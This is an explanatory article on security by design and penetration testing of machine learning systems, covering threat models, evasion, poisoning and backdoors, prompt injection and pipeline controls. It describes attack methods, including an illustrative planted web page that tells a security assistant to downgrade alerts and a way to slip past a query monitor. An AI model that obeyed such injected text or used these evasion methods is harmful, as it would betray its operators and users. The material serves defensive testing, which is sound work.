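# Security by design and penetration testing of machine learning systems

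## What security by design and penetration testing mean for machine learning

Machine learning is a way of building software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Organisations use it to filter spam, recognise faces, detect malware and answer questions in ordinary language. In many of these uses, someone gains when the system makes a mistake, and that person can target the examples, the inputs, the outputs or the ordinary software around the model.

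Security by design means identifying threats and building in protections before a system goes into use. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a system, within an agreed scope, that shows whether an attacker could exploit a weakness and with what result. Both practices come from conventional computer security. Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learned models. In their survey *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) date the field's first major work to 2004. That year Dalvi and colleagues, soon followed by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a simple filter and still leave it readable.

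### One classifier, stage by stage

The textbook chapter *Security and Privacy* uses the example of an image-sharing site that wants to remove pictures showing violence or calling for it. The site builds a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here "violent" and "acceptable". A large language model separately checks any text in the picture. The machine learning pipeline runs from data collection through training and deployment to monitoring, retraining and retirement, and an attacker can attack it at every step.

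The team starts by collecting pictures from public datasets, outside suppliers and the site's own users. An attacker can influence this material without breaking in, simply by contributing to a public dataset. In 2015 an anti-virus company that gathered virus samples through a web portal alleged that a competitor had uploaded harmless files as viruses to make the company's product raise false alarms. Very large datasets are even harder to guard. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that many consist of labels and links to other people's servers, so no single organisation controls the contents.

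Next, somebody has to label each picture. If the site pays crowd workers to do it, an attacker can sign up as one. If it treats users' reports as labels, an attacker can report harmless pictures.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until the output fits the labels on most examples. An attacker with access to the code could change the algorithm, a third-party library, or even the random number generator. A team that starts from a supplier's pre-trained model also inherits whatever the supplier, or an intruder at the supplier, put in it.

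Once the team deploys the classifier, every user controls its input. Users also see the result, because the picture either stays up or disappears, and a service that returns a confidence score reveals more. An attacker with no interest in any particular picture can submit so many that moderation falls behind and violent material stays online longer.

Monitoring and retraining reopen the earlier stages to outsiders. For example, an attacker who wants another person's picture taken down could upload several similar pictures, report them as violent from a second account, and wait for the next version of the model to be trained on those reports. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released in 2016, learned from its conversations, and within a day some users had taught it to produce antisemitic statements.

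A model with a known weakness may stay in use even after engineers have deployed a repaired version. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, had full access to deployed systems with millions of users. They found that where other software relied on a model's stored outputs, engineers had to keep the old version running beside the new one until the new one had processed enough data.

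All these stages depend on ordinary software, such as password logins, cloud storage, programming interfaces and the registry that holds finished models. An intruder who steals the right password can replace the classifier without having to craft images that fool it.

### The main families of attack

*Evasion* means altering an input at the time of use so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a user might slightly change a violent picture so that the classifier lets it through, even though people can still see the violence. This works because a trained model only approximates the boundary its designers intended, and the attacker looks for places where the two differ.

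*Poisoning* means altering training data, or the model itself, so that the trained model misbehaves, as with the false reports above. Some poisoning attacks add a *backdoor*, behaviour that appears only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small square of white pixels.

*Membership inference* means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. This could matter a good deal for the image site, because its examples of forbidden content may include pictures that someone used to harass a user.

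*Model extraction* means copying a model's parameters or behaviour by querying it. The copy has commercial value and lets an attacker practise evading the original model in private.

*Prompt injection* means placing instructions in text that a language model reads, so that the model serves the attacker instead of its operator or user. On the image site, the attacker could add text to the picture telling the model to delete user accounts. Whether this instruction does any harm depends partly on whether the designers allowed the model to delete accounts.

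### Reactive and proactive arms races

Biggio and Roli use the history of spam to show how attackers and designers respond to each other. Early filters examined the words of a message, so spammers misspelled the words that gave them away and added words typical of legitimate mail. In 2005 they avoided text analysis by putting the message inside an attached image, and large volumes of image spam followed in 2006 and 2007. Filter designers responded with signatures of known spam images and with optical character recognition, which extracts the text from an image so that a text filter can examine it. Spammers then covered their images with random noise, which hindered text extraction and made each copy look new to a signature filter. Designers moved on to classifiers that learned to recognise spam images from their visual features.

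Image spam later declined, but Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, call the cause debatable, so that last defence may not deserve the credit. Images took longer to generate than text and used more bandwidth, so spammers could send fewer of them. They suggest that if the contest had continued, spammers would have had to imitate legitimate photographs, with more colours and larger files, which would have raised their costs further. If that is right, the defence did not have to be perfect to be useful. Evtimov and colleagues argue more generally that complete protection is usually impossible and that the practical aim of security is to make an attack cost more than it is worth.

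Throughout this history, each side responded to what the other had already done. Biggio and Roli call this a *reactive* arms race. The attacker studies the defence and crafts an attack, the designer studies the attack and builds a countermeasure, and the cycle repeats. In a small example, a spammer writes "che4p" for "cheap", the designer retrains the filter on the new messages, and the spammer picks another spelling. A designer who works this way has no protection against attacks nobody has seen before.

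In a *proactive* arms race the designer plays both sides before release:

1. Identify the relevant threats to the system under design.
2. Simulate the corresponding attacks.
3. Devise countermeasures where the results call for them.
4. Repeat the process on the revised design, before deployment.

For a text-only spam filter, the designer would list the ways a message can reach a reader without passing through the text analyser, then send a test message as an image and find that it gets through. After adding an image check, the designer would attack that check too, perhaps with noise. The method's weak point is that it depends on foreseeing the attack, and it is unclear whether anybody in 2004 would have thought of images. Biggio, Corona and colleagues concede that it does not account for unknown or changing aspects of the attacker. They expect it to slow attackers down by requiring more time,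 skill and resources for each round, so that the classifier stays useful for longer with less supervision. They also note that in certain abstract models a defence that learns continually from past attacks can compete with a proactive one, so the case for anticipating attacks rests on practical grounds rather than mathematical proof.

The proactive cycle makes attack simulation part of design. A team usually chooses the features that represent each input, selects a model, trains it and measures its performance. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, add a "what-if" analysis to the selection and measurement steps. The team specifies what an attacker wants, knows and can do, then measures the classifier on data that such an attacker has altered. The results can change which model the team builds. *Wild Patterns* gives a hypothetical case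 of two classifiers, in which the one that is more accurate on clean data loses accuracy faster as the attack grows stronger. A team that expects attacks may reasonably prefer the other. If the team first simulates attacks after release, it has already chosen its model without this evidence. Simulation does not show how to fix the weaknesses it reveals, however, and these researchers treat the design of secure classifiers as a separate, open problem.

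Security by design also differs from security by obscurity, which relies on keeping details of the system secret. Security by design allows secrets if the designer can justify them. Machine learning makes this principle harder to follow. Evtimov and colleagues observe that publishing a model's architecture and parameters permits strictly stronger attacks, and that the designers they encountered preferred to keep both secret.

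### How a penetration test differs from other tests

An ordinary accuracy test estimates how often a model will be right on data like the data the team already has. In k-fold cross-validation, the team divides its data into k parts, trains on all but one, counts the errors on the part left out, and repeats until each part has served as the test. The method assumes that inputs and labels follow the same probability distribution in training and in use (p_train(x, y) = p_test(x, y)). This may stay roughly true for a while when no one is trying to fool the model, but an attacker has every reason to make it false. For example, a text classifier could have scored very well on email from 2004 and still have failed on a message that consisted of a picture, because there was no text to examine.

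A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. Some benchmarks include attacks, so their scores bear on security. But Evtimov and colleagues describe a benchmark as a static threat model, in which the attacker's capabilities never change, and cite defences that scored well on robustness until attackers who knew how they worked defeated them. Vassilev and colleagues report that papers on defences against evasion and poisoning routinely rest on different assumptions and methods, which makes their results hard to compare.

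A vulnerability scan checks a system against a list of known weaknesses. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) explains in its guidance on penetration testing that vulnerability testing only establishes that an insecure component is present, while a penetration tester exploits the weakness to see how far an attacker could get. The difference matters because scanners often raise false alarms, as NIST warns in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (2008). According to the same guide, most penetration testers look for combinations of vulnerabilities that yield more access than any one alone. On the image site, a scanner might flag an outdated software library. A penetration tester would try to get from that library to the model registry, swap the classifier for another and show that violent pictures now pass. A scanner is even less useful for finding the classifier's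 own errors, because a database of known software flaws doesn't list the pictures that this particular model misjudges.

A red-team exercise is broader than a penetration test. The red team imitates a realistic attacker to test the defenders as well as the system, and may deceive staff by email or telephone. The US federal control text that ATO Pathways reproduces describes such exercises as extending penetration testing to the organisation's ability to defend itself and keep its mission going. A penetration test of the image site might end once the testers had swapped the classifier, but a red team would also check whether anybody noticed.

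In AI, the term "red teaming" has become much looser. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a broad range of practices under that name, some so automated that they are close to benchmarking. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that the practice concentrates on the model and neglects the application around it. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives this objection some support, drawing on a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, but none reported scanning the system or exploiting its conventional software. None of the conventional papers reported an attack on an AI component. These counts cover only published research, and practice inside companies may differ. Still, a reader who sees "we red-teamed the model" has reason to ask what the testers attacked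 and whether they tested anything besides the model.

### Why learned behaviour complicates the test

When a penetration tester finds a flaw in conventional software, a programmer can often correct the faulty lines. A classifier that labels a violent picture as safe has no faulty line to correct, because the error comes from its parameters taken together, and retraining to remove it may change the model's answers on other inputs. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers have studied evasion of image classifiers for more than a decade with little progress on robustness. They add, fairly, that conventional security also has unpatchable flaws, such as Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors. Some failures of machine learning systems lie outside the model. Evtimov and colleagues often traced vulnerabilities to the handwritten code that combined the outputs of several models, which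 a programmer can repair in the usual way.

Results also vary between runs. A language model may answer the same request differently because its software picks words partly at random, or because the conversation or the retrieved documents have changed. Evtimov and colleagues found that an adversarial object held in front of a video camera fooled a vision model in some frames but not in others. One failed attempt is therefore weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. Suppose an attack works 5 percent of the time and each attempt is independent. A tester who tries it ten times has a roughly 60 percent chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing it succeed, while an attacker with a script can try it a thousand times. In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) therefore recommend that testers record the number of trials, the success rate and the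 exact conditions, including the model version and its settings.

Models also fail when nobody is attacking them. A classifier may let a violent drawing through because its training set held few drawings, or because the picture is ambiguous. Allahbakhsh and colleagues do not count such an error as a penetration. The tester has to show that an attacker with realistic access could cause the failure, and that the failure defeats a purpose of the system. Ordinary errors and attacks are easier to tell apart in a planned test, where the testers know what they did, than in live operation, where staff see only that a violent picture got through. Evtimov and colleagues observe that it is hard to tell whether a model has encountered something new or is under attack.

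## Modelling the attacker and defining a successful attack

In a planned test, the testers choose which attacker to imitate and what will count as success. They write down their choice of attacker as a threat model, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. For attacks on learned models, Biggio and Roli call these the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability, and derive the attacker's best plan from them.

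### Goal, knowledge and capability

An attacker's goal is defined first by the kind of damage they want to cause. In an *integrity* violation, the attacker gets something past the system while it keeps working for everyone else, as when a user gets a violent picture past the image site's classifier. In an *availability* violation, the system stops serving its legitimate users, for instance because poisoned training data makes it reject their holiday photographs. In a *privacy* violation, the attacker learns something confidential about the model, its data or its users.

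An attack is *targeted* if the attacker cares about particular inputs or a particular user, and *indiscriminate* if any will do. The error is *specific* if the attacker needs one particular wrong answer, and *generic* if any wrong answer will do. This second distinction matters only when there are more than two classes, because with two there is only one wrong answer. In one experiment, Biggio and Roli attacked a robot that tells 28 objects apart. An attacker who wants the robot to take a detergent bottle for a cup may have to change the image more than one who would accept any mistake. Some papers use "targeted" to mean a specific error, so testers should define the word when they use it.

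The tuple θ = (D, X, f, w) describes what the attacker knows. D is the training data, X is the set of features (the measurements of each input that the model uses), f is the learning algorithm together with the quantity it minimises during training, and w is the set of trained parameters. A hat over a symbol means that the attacker has to guess that component or build a substitute for it.

| Case | θ | What the attacker has |
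|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge (white-box) | (D, X, f, w) | Everything |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate data (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f, ŵ) | The features and the algorithm; the attacker collects similar data and trains a substitute model |
| Limited knowledge, surrogate learner (gray-box) | (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ) | The features only; the attacker picks an algorithm as well |
| Zero knowledge (black-box) | (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ) | The ability to query the system and see its answers |

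Biggio and Roli admit that the "zero" in "zero-knowledge attack" is an exaggeration. Anyone attacking a malware detector has to find out whether it analyses a program's code or runs the program and monitors its behaviour. If it runs the program, adding code that never executes will not change the result.

Papers also use terms such as "white-box" and "gray-box" inconsistently. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed 88 papers from four leading security conferences and found that one used "white-box" for an attacker who knew the model but not its training data, while another called such an attacker "gray-box". They propose replacing these terms with a statement of whether the attacker's knowledge of each component of the system is perfect, limited or zero. They also want papers to specify the form of the output, since an attacker who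 sees a confidence score learns more than one who sees only a label.

Capability covers which data the attacker can change and in what ways. An attacker with *causative* influence can alter training data as well as inputs, which permits poisoning. One with *exploratory* influence can alter only the inputs to a trained model, which permits evasion. The limits on change depend on the application. Disguised malware, for example, must still do its damage. If the attacker can add instructions but can't safely remove any, a feature that counts instructions can only increase. Biggio and Roli write Φ(D_c) for the set of all permitted modifications of the attacker's starting samples D_c.

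### From threat model to attack strategy

With these pieces in place, the attacker's plan becomes an optimisation problem. Let A(D′_c, θ) be a number that measures how well the modified samples D′_c serve the goal, given what the attacker knows. The optimal attack strategy is the permitted modification that makes this number as large as possible:

D_c* ∈ arg max A(D′_c, θ), over all D′_c in Φ(D_c)

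For evasion with a generic error, the attacker starts from an input x whose true class is k and looks for an altered input x′. Writing f_l(x′) for the model's score for class l, the problem is:

maximise max_{l≠k} f_l(x′) − f_k(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max and x_lb ≤ x′ ≤ x_ub

The first condition limits the distance between the original and the altered input. The second keeps each value within bounds, such as 0 to 255 for a pixel, and can also hold constant the parts of the image that the attacker cannot change. Suppose a violent picture scores 0.9 for "violent" and 0.1 for "acceptable". The objective starts at 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the attack succeeds once it exceeds zero. To cause a specific error, the attacker instead maximises the score of the desired class minus the highest score among the others.

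Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial inputs should differ as little as possible from the originals. Small changes are useful for studying how sensitive a model is, but a real attacker who can make larger changes will do so to get a more confident mistake. They therefore recommend repeating the attack with increasing values of d_max, the largest change allowed, and plotting the model's accuracy against them, which gives a *security evaluation curve*.

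### Penetration as a violated objective

A high value of A shows that the model makes the error the attacker wanted, but not that anyone came to harm, because other software or a person may act on the output. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore require a penetration to violate an *operational objective*, an outcome that the system has to preserve both in normal use and under attack. The attacker must use only the means that the threat model grants and must act through *AI-governed behaviour*, which is anything a learned model materially shapes, from a label to a command sent to another program. Other kinds of route to penetration now count alongside stealing an administrator's password.

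Their example is an imagined assistant in a security operations centre, the team that watches an organisation's network for intrusions. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up threat reports, recommends how severe each incident is and updates tickets. Destructive actions need a person's approval. The test has six steps:

1. *Define the operational objectives.* "The assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague to test. Their objective is that a high-severity incident must not be downgraded, closed or left out of escalation without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation.
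2. *Map the behaviour that affects each objective.* Here this includes the summary, the severity rating, the choice of evidence and any change to the ticket.
3. *Identify what the attacker can influence.* This attacker has no login and cannot see the assistant's instructions or change the model. But intruders leave text behind wherever they go, in file names, web addresses and email headers, and the assistant reads it.
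4. *Define behavioural failure.* The testers decide in advance that a rating below the escalation threshold counts, and so does a summary that omits signs of compromise. Clumsy wording does not.
5. *Run the scenarios.* The testers first confirm that the assistant escalates a known incident correctly. Then they plant a web page that looks like a software-update notice and tells automated systems to treat related alerts as false alarms, and they run the same incident repeatedly.
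6. *Report the evidence* that links the attacker's action to the violated objective.

Without the clean run in step 5, the testers could not tell whether the planted page caused the failure or the assistant would have misjudged the incident anyway. The attacker in this scenario never breaks into anything, so a test that looked only for unauthorised access might miss the attack.

### Three hard cases

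The assistant may underrate a severe incident even when nobody has planted anything. Allahbakhsh and colleagues would leave this to quality assurance, which seems right for a one-off mistake. But if the mistake recurs under conditions that an attacker can bring about or wait for, the attacker doesn't need to plant any text. For example, an intruder who learns that the assistant underrates incidents during nightly backups can wait for a backup before acting. This is a feasible attack, so testers should ask whether an outsider could arrange an error before they dismiss it.

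Practitioners also find it hard to decide what counts as an attack. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 139 practitioners, of whom 17.3 percent said that someone or something had circumvented their AI systems. Only five of them described an attack on machine learning. Two of those five reported image-recognition errors in autonomous vehicles and doubted that anybody had caused them on purpose.

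In the second case, the planted page leads the assistant to recommend closing the ticket, but the analyst refuses, so the attacker has influenced the model without defeating the security objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues call this a behavioural susceptibility, which may require monitoring or a narrower role for the model. Whether it remains only a susceptibility depends on how reliably the analyst catches bad recommendations. If the page works half the time and analysts overlook one bad recommendation in twenty, the attack succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, and an intruder who sets off a hundred alerts can expect two or three to be wrongly closed. The testers therefore have to test the analyst's check along with the model. They also need to settle how much delay matters, because the definition includes behaviour that "materially contributes" to a failure, and a misleading summary that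 delays an analyst by an hour might qualify.

The third case is an attack that needs access the attacker lacks. Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, examine a published attack on a model that detects improper access to hospital records. The attack assumes a doctor or nurse who has full access to the detection model and knows all or part of the access log. They calculate that 30 percent of an average week's log is about 24,700 entries, while a physician who saw twenty patients a day for seven days would know of 140. Under the behavioural definition, this does not count as a penetration by a doctor. An IT employee might have the necessary access, but they could probably bypass the detector altogether. The finding then belongs in a threat model for insiders, where tampering with the log may be a more urgent problem than fooling the model.

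Access can also change. The same paper describes how a misconfigured server at Clearview AI, a facial-recognition company, exposed source code and credentials that would have let an intruder download information about its models. Allahbakhsh and colleagues use the term "conditional penetration" for findings that hold only under certain configurations or permissions. A result that depends on a leak is better placed in that category than discarded.

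### How realistic the attacker should be

Researchers often assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, and critics object that real attackers rarely have or need it. The best-known evidence for this objection comes from phishing, the use of fake web pages to steal passwords and card numbers. Apruzzese and colleagues worked with a security company whose detector combined several image classifiers. In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, of which 9,174 got uncertain scores and went to human analysts. Two of the researchers checked these one by one for possible adversarial examples and stopped after about 4,600, when they had found 100.

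The tricks on those 100 pages were simple. Twenty-five pages altered the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it, with some pages using more than one trick. Others left out the name or the logo. The researchers concluded that the attackers were unlikely to have used gradient calculations, which use the model's own mathematics to find the most damaging change to an input, but added that they could not be certain without asking the attackers. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) reuses the same pages and repeats this caveat.

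The sample supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. It contains only pages that left the detector uncertain. A page that fooled the detector completely would have received a confident "legitimate" score and never reached an analyst, which is the result an optimising attacker aims for. The researchers also judged the pages by eye, so they were likely to miss changes too small to see. The study shows that crude tricks are common and sometimes work, but it can't show how rare sophisticated ones are.

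*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) found that simple, realistic evasion attacks that needed few resources degraded phishing detectors by 3 to 10 percent, although some detectors were immune to the most realistic attacks.

For other kinds of system, critics argue more from what attackers can access. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot see the gradients of a deployed network-intrusion detector, and that these detectors are not built for outsiders to query. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) likewise calls white-box attacks unrealistic against most deployed systems, because the systems' owners guard the parameters.

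Data on outsiders' access to machine learning systems are scarce. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) provides the most detailed, from a survey of 271 practitioners. Only 4.1 percent reported giving third parties the access needed for white-box evasion, and 34.6 percent reported giving the access needed for black-box evasion. When asked how many queries an outsider could make, 36.5 percent said none, 15.5 percent said fewer than 100 and 15.6 percent said there was no limit. Most of the black-box attacks compared in the paper needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, and only 4.8 percent of respondents reported a limit in that range.

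They read this as a mismatch between research and practice, which is correct for typical query limits. It is weaker evidence about exposure, because an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works wherever the limit is higher, as it was for about a quarter of the sample. The answers also cover only the access that practitioners knew about and were willing to report. For example, the email security company Proofpoint would presumably not have listed its spam scores as public, but Eykholt and colleagues describe how researchers found those scores in the headers of scanned emails, trained a copy of the model on them and used the copy to get past the original.

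Defenders of worst-case testing reply that a test should measure the defence, not the attacker's limitations. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) takes this position on language models and traces it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who held in 1883 that a secure system should withstand an enemy who knows its design. Biggio and Roli say that tests with perfect knowledge give empirical upper bounds on how much an attack can degrade performance. An attacker who knows everything can do whatever a less informed attacker can do, so with the same permitted changes the best fully informed attack is at least as harmful.

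In 2013, Šrndić and Laskov attacked their own detector of malicious PDF files as aggressively as they could. They succeeded on 0.025 percent of the files and supposed that the model's nonlinear form made it robust. Biggio and Roli recount how an attack designed for nonlinear models later defeated detectors of this kind, so the low success rate in the first test reflected a weak attack rather than a robust model.

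The bound has two gaps, though. The first is that testers never know whether they have found the worst case. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) claims only an "evaluation worst case", the worst its own search procedure found. Some defences make the search fail without making the model any safer. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) identifies a way defences can hide the gradients that standard attacks rely on, and reports getting around seven of nine defences accepted at one conference. A white-box test may therefore find little damage only because the testers searched badly.

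The second gap, which matters more for the phishing pages, is that the bound holds only for the changes in Φ. Even if a team assumes the attacker has full knowledge of a logo classifier, a test that allows only tiny changes to each pixel does not show whether the attacker could evade the classifier by cropping the logo.

Worst-case tests also disadvantage defenders. Eykholt and colleagues object that these tests isolate the model and so ignore the protection gained by monitoring users' behaviour. In their experiment, an attack that used only the model's scores fooled an image classifier in all 100 trials. When a monitor blocked users who sent several nearly identical images, the attack succeeded in 13 of 100 trials. Attackers could get around the monitor by sending unrelated images between the similar ones, but they then needed many more queries and had to guess how far back the monitor's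 records went.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Apruzzese and colleagues accept that researchers may reasonably assume an attacker with perfect knowledge, and object mainly on behalf of companies that cannot afford to test everything. Access to gradients also doesn't matter much. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) suggests that an attacker without them could follow much the same strategy by trying random changes and keeping the best. A team with a limited budget would do well to test the changes real attackers make first, then assume a more knowledgeable attacker and measure how much worse the results get.

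### A threat model for a payment-fraud classifier

In this invented example, an online electronics shop uses a classifier to give each card payment a fraud score between 0 and 1. The shop declines payments that score 0.8 or more, and staff review those between 0.5 and 0.8 before any goods leave the warehouse. The attackers are two people with 40 stolen cards and two weeks to carry out the attack.

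Their *goal* is to get the shop to send them goods. This is an integrity violation, targeted at their own payments. The classifier has only two classes, so specific and generic errors are the same.

*Knowledge.* The attackers have limited knowledge of every component, (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ). They can see the payment form and guess some of the features. They learn whether a payment went through but never see the score, and a refusal may come from the card's bank instead of the shop. If staff review the payment, the answer takes a day. Apruzzese and colleagues observe that such delayed and ambiguous feedback is normal for security systems, though most research assumes an immediate answer.

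*Capability.* The attackers have exploratory influence only. Someone who files false fraud reports to corrupt the next round of training needs a separate threat model. The fields they can change are these:

| Field | Can the attackers change it? | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Yes | €100 to €400 |
| Time of payment | Yes | Any hour |
| Delivery address | Yes | Three places where they can collect parcels |
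| Device and browser details | Yes | Any plausible combination |
| Attempts on this card today | Upwards only | 1 to 5 |
| Country of the card's bank | No | Fixed by the card |
| Cardholder's past spending | No | Also hidden from the attackers |

*Query limit.* A card locks after five attempts in a day, but the shop counts attempts by card, so 40 cards allow 200 attempts a day and 1,000 in five days. Eykholt and colleagues warn of the same loophole in monitors that keep a separate history for each account. The two weeks belong in the threat model because query counts are a poor measure of effort. In a 2021 phishing-evasion contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, the winning pair used 320 queries over 42 days, while a lone contestant used 608 and finished in 12 days.

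*Failure threshold.* The shop's objective is that no more than 5 percent of disguised fraudulent payments end with goods worth at least €100 leaving the warehouse. The testers randomly select 200 past fraudulent payments that the classifier declined in their original form. They develop their disguises on other payments, within the limit of 1,000 attempts. They then try each of the 200 payments up to five times on a copy of the system, with staff reviewing payments as usual. Each payment counts as one success or one failure, however many times the testers try it.

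Chance affects the result, so the threshold needs a margin. If the true success rate were exactly 5 percent, the testers would see four or fewer successes less than 3 percent of the time, and 16 or more less than 5 percent of the time. The team can agree beforehand that up to four successes is a pass, 16 or more is a fail, and anything in between means testing more payments.

The threshold reflects what the shop can tolerate, so an attack can exceed it without being profitable. If a stolen card costs €15 and the goods from one purchase resell for €60, attackers need to succeed with one card in four to break even, before counting their time. A success rate of 10 percent would breach the objective and still lose them money. The shop might then reasonably address a more profitable fraud first, although this attack could become profitable if the price of stolen cards falls.

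In a second run, the testers get the real features and parameters, but the table of changeable fields stays the same. Suppose the first run produces three successes and the second produces 70. The shop meets its objective today, but only while the model stays secret. The difference between the two results measures how much a leaked model file would help an attacker.

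## Building security into each stage of the pipeline

The shop's payment classifier met its objective only while the model stayed secret. The shop could retrain it, guard the model file more closely, count payment attempts by delivery address as well as by card, or hold expensive orders for a day. Each of these design decisions hinders some attacks but costs money or reduces accuracy or convenience.

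The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's adviser on computer security, collected such decisions for every stage of the pipeline in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022). It developed the principles by "red-teaming" a generic workflow, looking for weaknesses at each step of a typical project rather than attacking one real system. The principles therefore apply to many kinds of model, but they include no measurements of how well each control works. The NCSC does not intend them as a checklist or a way to grade systems. They do not cover reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward.

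The NCSC has since revised its 2022 principles as *Machine learning principles*. DataGuidance's *UK* news notice dates the update to 22 May 2024, and the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* refers to the principles. Most of the advice is unchanged, but the revision adds prompt injection and malicious model files. One new example suggests a shift in emphasis. In 2022 the NCSC illustrated early planning with adversarial training (training a model on altered inputs). The revision instead uses a chat assistant and recommends filtering user input and limiting the private data the model can reach.

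Newer research pays more attention to the software that connects the stages. Machine learning operations (MLOps) is the practice of automating the path from data to deployed model. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025) maps attacks on that path to MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and warns that a single misconfiguration can expose credentials and let an attacker poison training data. The NCSC recommends the same automation because it makes checks consistent and changes traceable. Together, these points imply that the account running the automation needs tighter control than any single engineer's account.

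### Collecting and labelling data

The image-sharing site could record where each picture came from, who collected it and who labelled it. If a supplier turns out to be dishonest, the team can remove everything that supplier provided. The NCSC also recommends naming an owner for each dataset and using version control, which stores earlier states of the data so that the team can return to one it trusts. Keeping these records takes staff time and storage, and a team that insists on known sources will have less data.

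Datasets that consist of links need an extra check. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes attackers who take over expired web domains and put malicious content at previously trusted addresses. A team can guard against this by storing each picture's *hash*, a short value computed from the file's contents. If someone replaces a picture, the new file's hash won't match the stored one, and the team's software can reject the file. The software will also reject pictures that their owners have only resized, so the dataset shrinks over time.

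A hash stored beside the data offers little protection against an intruder who can change both. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) proposes a digital signature for every pair of picture and label. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. If an intruder later changes the picture or the label, the check fails. An attacker therefore has to act before the signing, either by submitting a picture that misleads the model despite its correct label or by getting hired as a labeller. Both routes affect only new data, so the team can fall back on the older set. However, the team has to manage the keys, and a signature doesn't show that the label was right when it was signed.

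The NCSC suggests guarding against dishonest labellers by having several people label each item and never giving one person the whole dataset. Suppose an attacker controls 5 percent of the labellers and the site assigns pictures at random. With one labeller per picture, the attacker decides 5 percent of the labels. With three labellers and a majority vote, the attacker must control at least two of the three, which happens for about 0.7 percent of pictures, but the site pays for three times as much labelling.

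If trusted data is scarce, the NCSC prefers a small or synthetic dataset to an untrusted one, although synthetic data can exaggerate patterns in the real data it imitates. The NCSC treats methods for finding poisoned examples as a last resort, because researchers have tested them mainly in academic settings.

### Models, libraries and files from outside

Downloading a pre-trained model saves most of the cost of training, but the model may have been tampered with. The NCSC cites researchers who altered a language model to give false answers and uploaded it to a public model hub disguised as a popular model. Checking the publisher's identity would hinder that attack, but it would not protect against a careless publisher, and it would rule out some useful models from unknown publishers.

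Attackers can also download a well-known base model, develop an attack on it and try the attack on a product built from that model. The NCSC therefore advises teams to weigh the risk before announcing which model they built on. However, withholding this information means customers and outside researchers learn less about the product.

Opening a model file can be dangerous even if the model itself is sound. Python's pickle format, which many machine learning tools use, can carry instructions that the computer executes as it loads the file. The NCSC recommends scanning pickle files but warns that tools for checking code and data remain imperfect. A stricter policy is to accept only formats that hold the parameters and no executable code, such as safetensors. A team that adopts this policy would have to obtain the model's code separately, convert older files on an isolated machine and do without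 some models.

Signing protects the model file from tampering after training. The training system signs the finished model, and the production server refuses any file whose signature fails verification. An intruder who swaps the image site's classifier in the registry would also need the signing key, so the team should store that key outside the registry. A valid signature does not rule out a backdoor, because a team can unknowingly sign a model trained on poisoned data.

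For libraries, the NCSC recommends monitoring public lists of known flaws and keeping a machine learning bill of materials, an inventory of the datasets, models and software in the system. The team can then look up which models a reported flaw affects. An outdated inventory may do harm, since it can lead the team to believe that the system doesn't use a vulnerable library when it does.

### Training environments and model capacity

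Training brings valuable data together with outside code. *Towards Secure MLOps* describes malicious scripts hidden in shared notebooks, the interactive documents in which many data scientists write and run code. It also describes the ShadowRay attacks, in which weak authentication let intruders seize computing resources and copy data. A team can limit such damage by using separate environments for experiments and release training. Researchers experiment in an environment that holds no private data. The release environment trains the model from approved code and signed data, and only it can send models to the registry. This separation requires duplicate infrastructure and slows the move from experiment to product, which MLOps is meant to speed up.

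Raff and colleagues recommend that the team keep a trusted archive of the data disconnected from the network and train on a working copy that contains deliberate marks. If a thief takes the working copy and trains a model on it, the marks may help to identify the source of the data, but they do not prevent the theft.

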